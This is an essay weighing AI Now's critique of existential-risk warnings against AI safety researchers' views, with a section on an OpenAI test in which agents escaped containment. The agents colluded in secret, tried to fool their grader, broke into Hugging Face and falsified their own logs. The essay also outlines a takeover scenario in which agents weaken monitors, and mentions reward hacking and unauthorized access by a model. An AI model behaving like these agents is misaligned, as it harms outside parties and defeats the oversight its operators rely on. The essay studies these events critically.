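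AI Now argues that warnings about AI's dangers can attract support for building it, just as promises about its benefits can. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do. Both claims assume that the technology will be enormously powerful. Anyone who believes either one has a reason to fund the company most likely to build it, and a government has a reason to make sure its own country builds it first. AI Now also thinks the fears are exaggerated because current systems are flawed, but its argument about who benefits from them doesn't depend on that.

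The argument combines six causal claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What AGI talk or warnings supposedly do | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Attract investment | Investors who give AGI or its dangers as a reason to invest |
| Make the present course look inevitable | People who object to the race but think nobody can stop it |
| Feed a race with China | Officials who justify export controls or subsidies by the danger of AI |
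| Narrow the debate to faster or slower | Fewer proposals on labor, competition or discrimination when the pace of AI is in the news |
| Advertise AI (the "Streisand effect") | People who have heard warnings adopting AI faster than people who haven't |
| Displace other experts | Hospitals, schools or employers consulting staff and parents less because they expect AGI |

### Did fear help to build the companies?

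AI Now says that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton explained why he had become scared of the technology he helped build. This doesn't support a causal claim, because Hinton did that work before he became alarmed. Yoshua Bengio's history is similar. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years and changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out. Both men's research sped up AI, but their fear can't have been the reason for it.

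Anthropic fits the claim much better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to cure diseases and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He came to believe that a company that built AI carefully could make the whole industry safer, which led to the founding of Anthropic. He adds that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. AI Now says skilled staff are one of the scarce resources that keep a few companies ahead, so concern about risk has helped Anthropic compete. Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is close to what AI Now accuses him of.

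There is less evidence that warnings about existential risk attracted investment. Neither OpenAI's founding sentence nor Amodei's account of Anthropic's origins mentions an investor who invested because AI was dangerous. The AI Now Institute offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that cloud providers profit as others come to depend on AI. Microsoft, which backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which backed Anthropic, all sell cloud computing. They would have had this motive even without warnings about extinction.

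Anthropic's share price offers a hint in AI Now's favor. On November 30, 2026, Amodei called for limits on AI's progress and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors evidently didn't treat the news as a disaster. But the shares had fallen below their offering price only a week earlier, and one morning's trading can't show what investors thought about the danger itself.

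Some of AI Now's allies make a stronger accusation. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story the AI industry imposed on everyone else. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thinks a financial bubble has inflated the idea. Yet El Louadi also traces it to I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, fifty years before OpenAI existed, so the industry didn't invent the idea, though it may have made it famous.

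### Do warnings advertise AI?

AI Now claims that warnings make AI seem so impressive that more people adopt it, which strengthens the companies the warnings were meant to restrain. It calls this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house led far more people to look at it. AI Now uses the term loosely, since people who warn about AI want attention.

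For warnings about existential risk to increase AI use, they have to make people think AI is more powerful, and that belief has to make people use it more. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the first step, because people who read extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. But the experiments mainly measured opinions, so they provide little evidence about the second step. A better test would be to show warnings to some people and not others, then track how much each group uses AI over the following months.

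ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion users in September 2026.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on October 8, 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

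The growth in use is consistent with a Streisand effect, but use could also have grown because people found AI useful or had no choice. AI Now's own report describes employers pressing software engineers to use coding assistants, and cloud companies automatically giving customers new AI features and then raising the price. Both practices could increase use even if nobody had heard a warning. The user figures are also worldwide, while the poll covers only Americans.

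The poll counts against the other half of the claim, that warnings strengthen companies "rather than curbing their power". People can be impressed by a technology and still want to restrain it. Gardels (2026) argued in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* that company insiders make the public more anxious when they admit the danger. Politicians have begun to act on that anxiety. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). The title of an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, uses the industry's warnings as a reason to shut the industry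 down.

Warnings about existential risk are a poor way to advertise AI if they frighten the public and lead legislators to propose restrictions. But those proposals may not become law, and AI Now could fairly reply that public fear has not yet driven away many of the companies' customers.

### China and resignation

AI Now argues that existential-risk warnings encourage the United States to keep supposedly dangerous tools away from China, and that this reasoning supports ever stricter export controls. Amodei's essay is good evidence for this. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants to maintain export controls. But fear of AI also leads him to ask for cooperation with China on safety, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline between the two countries to report AI incidents.

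One of AI Now's own examples shows that a race can start without fear of extinction. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a failed attempt at broad advances in AI. Military ambitions, business opportunities and anxiety about Japan drove the program. Existential risk gives today's rivalry another justification, but the rivalry would probably exist without it.

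AI Now's claim about inevitability has better support, from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control. As one would expect from AI Now's argument, they were helping to build something they feared because they expected someone else to build it anyway.

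The complaint that the debate has narrowed to two positions is also partly right. At a San Francisco conference in September 2026, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown while Nvidia's chief executive advised companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which summarized a *Guardian* report. Amodei's proposals for legislation also include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, but none of his five principles is about wages, discrimination or market power.

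The two sides have started to use similar language about AI companies. Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". The next month, AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* described Kate Brennan, a senior director at AI Now, as steering a *New York Times* discussion away from "abstract risk" and toward harms caused by companies willing to "gamble with our lives and our economy".

### Who counts as an expert?

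AI Now also claims that talk of AGI lets technologists push aside people such as nurses and the parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. *Artificial Power* makes the same complaint about AI in higher education and agriculture. AI Now says workers appear as "collateral damage" in predictions that AGI will transform work, when they should be helping to decide how the change happens.

One of its examples shows how experts in a subject can catch mistakes that AI experts will miss. Researchers claimed in *Nature* that an automated laboratory guided by AI had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticized the paper for overlooking systematic errors.

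But the *Nature* paper made a specific claim about materials, and readers didn't have to believe in AGI to be misled by it. AI Now also says that workers and parents have been fighting for influence for a decade, so AGI talk could only have made an old problem worse. To show that it did, AI Now would need an example, such as a hospital that stopped consulting its nurses because the managers expected AGI, and it doesn't give one. Warnings seem especially unlikely to have this effect, because hospital managers who think AI is dangerous have more reason to ask their nurses about it.

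### Should safety researchers work at frontier companies?

Safety researchers disagree about whether their fears justify building the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the most direct argument that they do, saying that researchers need powerful models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He believes researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

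This argument is persuasive for deception, which is hard to study in a model that can't deceive. But the same argument will apply to the next generation of models, which may be dangerous in new ways, so it gives a reason to build each new system without indicating when to stop.

Amodei calls his other argument the "Race to the Top". He argues that a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff to it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. There is some evidence that this works. Other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did. But rivals can just as easily copy a company that weakens its commitments, and several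 leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause. Amodei claims that AI is safer than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Bengio thinks this strategy has failed. On October 8, 2026, he asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepts that they have "real reasons" to stay, such as access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and he rejects the arguments that America must beat China or that one company must beat the others. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

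AI Now's argument doesn't account well for people like Bengio and Benton, who believe the warnings and have concluded that the industry should lose some of its best staff.

Bengio doesn't want everyone to stop building AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that won't scheme and will follow people's safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he says he has a plan to secure billions more. So warnings can attract money for AI, as AI Now says, but this money is going to an organization without shareholders.

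### Six weeks or three days

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No law required the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

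The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled how much postponing an Anthropic training run would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime.

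The group expects more from another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days per model, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
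|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay supports Amodei's case, because Anthropic would have had little reason to give up six weeks in a close race if his warnings were only marketing. The AI Futures Project's estimate supports Bengio's case, because it suggests that even a large sacrifice by a leading company barely slows the race. The estimate also supports binding rules, which could impose a longer delay on every company at once.

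But the estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safe the models will be then. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could reduce the risk even if that date hardly changes.

Because the estimate assumes that dangerous capabilities are coming soon, it gives AI Now's critique little support. The delay supports the critique better. Amodei, who warns about these systems as prominently as anyone in the industry, postponed the next one by a few weeks and still regards stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable".

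Some people who share Amodei's fears find this absurd. The Swedish writer Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. Häggström, who wants the driver to stop, changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) after reading about the 14-day wait.

Amodei's case for continuing depends on his belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland and his colleagues think getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. They want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an agreement. If the talks fail and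 China seems determined to race, they want development to resume, but as slowly as possible "without losing to China".

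## Are the dangers of frontier AI speculative?

AI Now has treated extreme risks from AI as speculative since 2023, and it argues that current systems are weaker than their makers advertise. By contrast, Amodei and his critics in the safety field all expect advanced AI to become very dangerous, though they disagree about how fast to build it.

AI Now treats three separate questions as one: whether the systems are capable, whether they act against their operators' intentions, and whether that could lead to extinction. These questions are separate because a highly capable system could do exactly what it was told, and a system that ignored its instructions could be too weak to hurt anyone. Since AI Now presented its evidence in 2025, much more evidence has emerged about capability, a fair amount about unintended behavior, and very little about extinction.

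### AI Now's evidence in 2025

The AI Now Institute relied mainly on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In results published in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The institute added that 84% considered the neural networks behind large models "insufficient to achieve AGI".

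The institute also drew on scholars such as Emily Bender and Henry Farrell for the deeper objection that a large model can't create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.

The AI Now Institute also dismissed the high test scores that companies cited as signs that AGI was near. It said that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, "gauge only a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions" and were poor evidence that AI would cure cancer. Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, had similarly complained that such tests reward obedient students rather than people who challenge what they have learned.

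The survey is weaker evidence than AI Now needs. It covered one route to AGI, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI to come from a new method. AI could also become dangerous without being AGI. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, calls the question of AGI "a red herring" for this reason, although he is a well-known skeptic of the industry's claims. AI Now ought to agree, since most of its work is about harm from far simpler systems.

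### What AI has done since

By September 2026, AI models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

A high score on FrontierMath is open to the complaint that the test is narrow. Solutions to open problems are better evidence, because nobody has an answer for the model to copy. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

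On December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

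These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that large models only remix. Even if the proofs recombine known techniques, so do most proofs by human mathematicians.

The 76% may still turn out to be right about scaling, because companies have not only made models bigger but also changed how they train them. AI Now is also right that mathematics is unusual in that anyone can check the answers. A model that settles a famous conjecture may still mistranslate an intercepted phone call. But this shows that AI's abilities are uneven, whereas AI Now made a general claim in 2025 about "the shallowness of today's AI models".

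### Was Claude Mythos Preview overhyped?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organizations to help them secure their own code.

Heidy Khlaaf was skeptical of the announcement. In comments to journalists that the AI Now Institute lists, she called it "a marketing post" and a way for Anthropic to show that it was "open for business". She said Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. The restricted release also kept independent experts from checking the company's claims.

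A tool's false-positive rate is how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. A person has to examine each report, so a tool that reports ten real flaws among thousands of false alarms may be worse than no tool.

Outsiders checked some of Anthropic's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when models were already improving fast. The improvement was largest in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT.

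The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It separates finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits one, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had judged the two models equally good based on results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

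The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's program offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

The curl code library allows a more direct comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was any better at finding problems than earlier tools.

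Khlaaf asked good questions, and the answers are mixed. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview produces fewer false alarms than earlier models because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. The curl maintainers also thought it produced few false alarms, though four of the five reports they received were wrong. Five reports are far too few to give a general rate, and Epoch doesn't offer one. Epoch also compares Mythos Preview mainly with other AI models, so Khlaaf's request for a comparison with conventional security tools is still largely unmet.

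An announcement can advertise a product and still be accurate, so her phrase "a marketing post" doesn't settle much. People worried about AI also had doubts. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organization that encourages people to work on risks from AI, had made a video about the model's dangers days after its release. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question.

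The attack on HAWK supports Anthropic's claims more strongly. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents with signatures that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to forge. It was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had examined it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure this strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits, for example, makes the attacker's job about 18 billion billion times easier.

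The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute it, withdrew their proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The discovery endangered no one because HAWK was not yet in use, but the model had found a weakness that specialists had missed.

AI Now has itself produced evidence that current systems are dangerous. In July 2026, its researchers showed that an AI coding agent asked to check software for security holes could run an attacker's code instead. AI Now tends to present such failures as a reason to doubt the companies' boasts, but an easily fooled agent is more dangerous if it is also skilled at hacking.

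### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mythos Preview's record is evidence of what a model can do on request, while the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is evidence of how models act without being asked.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flawed software. It had turned off their usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an article in *Time*, reported that agents got out of the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, and OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

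Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

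It usually started with an agent whose task was impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to check their method. They began looking for ways to fool the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, the grader didn't check their method, so the original cheat would have succeeded.

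The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small tests. Soon after the break-in, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, had said people were lucky that such AIs didn't seem able to cover their tracks (KSJD, *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves*, 2026). METR's report shows that some had been trying to do so. But they were trying to fool the grader, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

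METR was candid about the limits of its work. OpenAI set the dates and questions and could redact information that wasn't public. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely heavily on AI to read them. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The agreement didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the subject that mattered most to Khlaaf.

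### Negligent company or rogue machines?

Khlaaf thinks that headlines about rogue machines were misleading. In a television interview, Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said OpenAI had trained agents to attack computer systems and work together, given them vague goals, and put them in an insecure environment without monitoring them. In her account, the agents' behavior was largely predictable. She called talk of autonomy or intent "a very convenient framing" because it excuses OpenAI while making its models look unstoppable.

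The known facts about the test environment support her. It was connected to a service for downloading software, so it was never properly sealed. Nuclear plants, which Khlaaf used to audit, often physically isolate their critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company doesn't by default monitor the system where it evaluates models.

Khlaaf got one detail wrong when she said OpenAI had given the agents an impossible task "just to see what happens". METR found that the impossible tasks were a mistake in the test, whose designers couldn't always tell whether a particular flaw was exploitable. She had told NBC News in July that the trouble came from "a task with poor parameters", which fits METR's finding better.

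Her claim that the agents were just pursuing the goal OpenAI had trained them to pursue is more doubtful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, took a similar view the day after OpenAI's disclosure, telling Fortune (2026) he thought the agents had followed their goal in a clever and unexpected way, a case of reward hacking. But METR later found that agents joined the attack even though they had acknowledged in writing that it was outside their task. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if they were pursuing a high score.

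Khlaaf attributes the behavior to companies training agents to cooperate, and says the messages may imitate old hackers' forums in the training data. She could well be right about how the behavior arose, but OpenAI still didn't want it. When safety researchers call a model misaligned, they usually mean that training produced behavior its designers didn't intend. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word in that sense, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. METR also wants to know how such motives arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

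The two accounts mostly describe the same failure at different levels. The break-in required both a badly sealed environment and agents willing to go outside their task. If the agents had given up on impossible tasks, they would not have left the environment, even though it was badly sealed. Better sealing would not have stopped them from trying to cheat, but it would have prevented them from attacking another company.

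Calling the agents misaligned does not excuse OpenAI either. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Khlaaf and the safety researchers disagree mainly over whether good engineering will be enough as models improve. She thinks basic precautions would have prevented the incident. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said the company always tries to close the gaps that models find, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Khlaaf's argument is stronger for testing, since a company can disconnect a test from the internet altogether. It can't disconnect the agents it sells, because customers buy them largely for their ability to use the internet and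 other software.

OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos had gained unauthorized access during internal use, which was discovered when the model emailed a researcher. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The cause could be poor security throughout the industry, the way companies train agents, or both. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, suggests both in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. He says that models pursue their goals by any available means unless somebody trains them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to impose controls voluntarily.

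### From a break-in to extinction

Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident seems "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. This is her personal view rather than a finding of the investigation. She describes how it could happen:

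1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They draw in newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.
3. The company hands more of its work to these models, until they control how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which lets the agents seize power.

Cotra expects that frontier agents will be capable of the first step within about six months. She isn't predicting a takeover by then.

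Cotra's "50%" isn't a measurement, because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over the world. The break-in is some evidence for the first step, since it shows that large groups of agents can cooperate secretly for days. We can learn little from it about the last two steps, which depend on how much power people hand over. The agents also put most of their effort into beating an exam. Cotra replies that they could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a grader, but we can't tell from the incident whether future agents will try to fool people.

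Khlaaf told Amanpour and Company that she completely disagreed with Cotra. She said METR lacked the system logs it needed and had speculated from the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's transcripts did include the agents' actions, though the false entries partly support her complaint. But Khlaaf also accepted that people could build AI in a way that leads to a runaway catastrophe. If that happened, she said, it would be "because we were negligent". She compared it to Chernobyl, which didn't mean that a nuclear plant was superintelligent.

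This concession is significant because if negligence can turn AI into a catastrophe, the danger doesn't depend on whether the machines have intentions, and anyone who wants to rule it out has to show that companies will be careful. Khlaaf has spent much of her career arguing that they aren't. But her concession covers catastrophe in general, and a disaster like Chernobyl falls far short of human extinction.

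### How small a chance is worth studying?

People who doubt every step of Cotra's scenario still have to decide whether it deserves serious study. The philosopher Huw Price, who wrote *Nature and the Machines* with Matthew Connelly, criticized the journal *Nature* for telling people to stop talking about extinction without considering the consequences of being wrong. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to justify a serious assessment.

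With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year is equivalent to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. The 2025 survey does not come close to ruling out a risk of that size. Suppose a researcher who called AGI through scaling "very unlikely" meant a 5% chance, and thought there was only a 1% chance that AGI would then cause extinction. The combined chance is 0.05%, which is equivalent to four million deaths.

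An obvious problem with this reasoning is that anyone can invent a catastrophe and assign it a small probability. Richards and colleagues made the related point that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids. But governments do pay astronomers to look for asteroids, and Price's argument similarly supports studying the risk from AI. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, that governments should slow the industry down, or that they should take money from work on welfare algorithms.

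Cotra's scenario also differs from an invented one because researchers can study parts of it. For instance, they can test whether agents can hide from a company's monitors and whether changes in training make them less inclined to try. If agents kept failing to hide as they grew more capable, that would be a good reason to worry less.

Khlaaf has taken a similar position. While she worked at OpenAI, she recommended regulation as strict as the nuclear industry's. She told colleagues that she didn't expect the disasters they feared, but that people who did should support such regulation. She now says that she has never seen the AI companies or safety groups propose it. Her criticism is fair to most of the companies but less fair to the safety researchers who backed SB 1047 and its ban on dangerous releases.

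Assessing the dangers of frontier AI requires knowing about its failures, but the law doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose them. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines. Alex Bores wrote that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, would have covered the break-in, but that the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

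## What would AI Now do instead, and would safety researchers agree?

AI Now and many safety researchers agree that a company shouldn't set its own safety standards or choose which failures to report. They agree less about what should replace that arrangement.

In 2023, AI Now and the advocacy groups EPIC and Accountable Tech recommended "zero trust" in AI companies. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, adopt simple prohibitions, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems work as claimed and aren't harmful. AI Now developed these ideas into a longer program in *Artificial Power*.

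### AI Now's program

AI Now would ban some uses of AI. Insurers couldn't use it to deny health claims, for example, and companies couldn't use surveillance data to set prices or wages. AI Now prefers such bans to audits and risk assessments, which depend on well-equipped regulators and, in its view, have often strengthened the leading companies.

AI Now still wants independent testing of the systems it wouldn't ban. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, would not be exempt and would have to publish detailed information about their training data. Power grids, nuclear facilities and armed forces couldn't use a foundation model until it had passed the traditional tests of safety engineering.

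Enforcing existing law would take more staff. As of January 2025, AI Now knew of only two federal agencies with the technical ability to investigate companies' use of AI: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Both have since lost much of their technical staff. AI Now also wants agencies to make companies delete any model they trained on improperly obtained data, a remedy the FTC has already used.

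The proposals on corporate power go furthest. Big tech companies would have to sell their cloud businesses, cloud companies would have to stay out of the market for foundation models, and chip designers couldn't invest in AI developers. AI Now also wants to halt new large data centers until governments have protected local residents and electricity customers.

Finally, councils of people affected by a system would help decide whether to use it at all. There are small precedents. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were. In Pennsylvania, a union negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state government's use of generative AI. But nurses have influence because a hospital can't run without them. The Dutch families accused of fraud had nothing the tax office needed, so a council would need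 legal powers to give people like them the same influence.

### How approval before sale would work

AI Now would require companies to prove that a product is safe before selling it, much as drug companies do. It brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to consider whether AI needs its own version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. According to AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), many of them concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form."

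A drug goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company gets permission to test the drug on people.
2. It agrees with FDA staff on "end points", the outcomes that would show the drug works, such as lower blood pressure.
3. It runs trials and gives the FDA the results, along with extensive internal records.
4. The FDA weighs the benefits against the risks, and approves or refuses the drug.
5. After approval, doctors and others report problems, and a dangerous drug can still come off the market.

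Congress put the burden of proof on drug makers in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. At first the makers only had to show that a drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to show that a drug worked.

AI Now wants AI regulators to check both that a product is safe and that it works, because nobody can weigh benefits against harms without evidence of the benefits. Suppose a company wants to sell software that detects welfare fraud, and that 100 of every 10,000 families commit it. The software catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest families, or 495. The company could truthfully advertise that its software classifies 95% of families correctly, even though 495 of the 585 families it flags, or 85%, are innocent.

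At present, an American agency could buy this software without any standard test, and its errors might come to light only through a journalist or whistleblower. Under an FDA-style system, the company and the regulator would agree in advance on an end point, such as the share of accusations that prove correct. The company would then have to test the software in real welfare offices. If it failed, nobody could sell it for that purpose. AI Now expects that some kinds of AI would have trouble passing such a test, because researchers lack good methods for confirming the supposed benefits of these systems.

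### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A foundation model has no single purpose, so a regulator can't list every use in advance and agree on an end point for each. AI Now therefore thinks drug-style approval suits finished products better than the models underneath them. For those models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. The Ada Lovelace Institute was more optimistic about applying the drug-style approach to foundation models. Its *Safe before sale* (2023) applied lessons from the FDA to the most capable ones, with recommendations for each layer of the supply chain.

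Other differences between drugs and AI would cause trouble even for finished products. A drug stays the same after approval, while a company may update an AI system every week. A patient usually takes a drug for their own benefit, but employers and police forces use AI on other people, who may not know about it. Doctors can refuse to prescribe a bad drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, but AI has few equivalents of either check.

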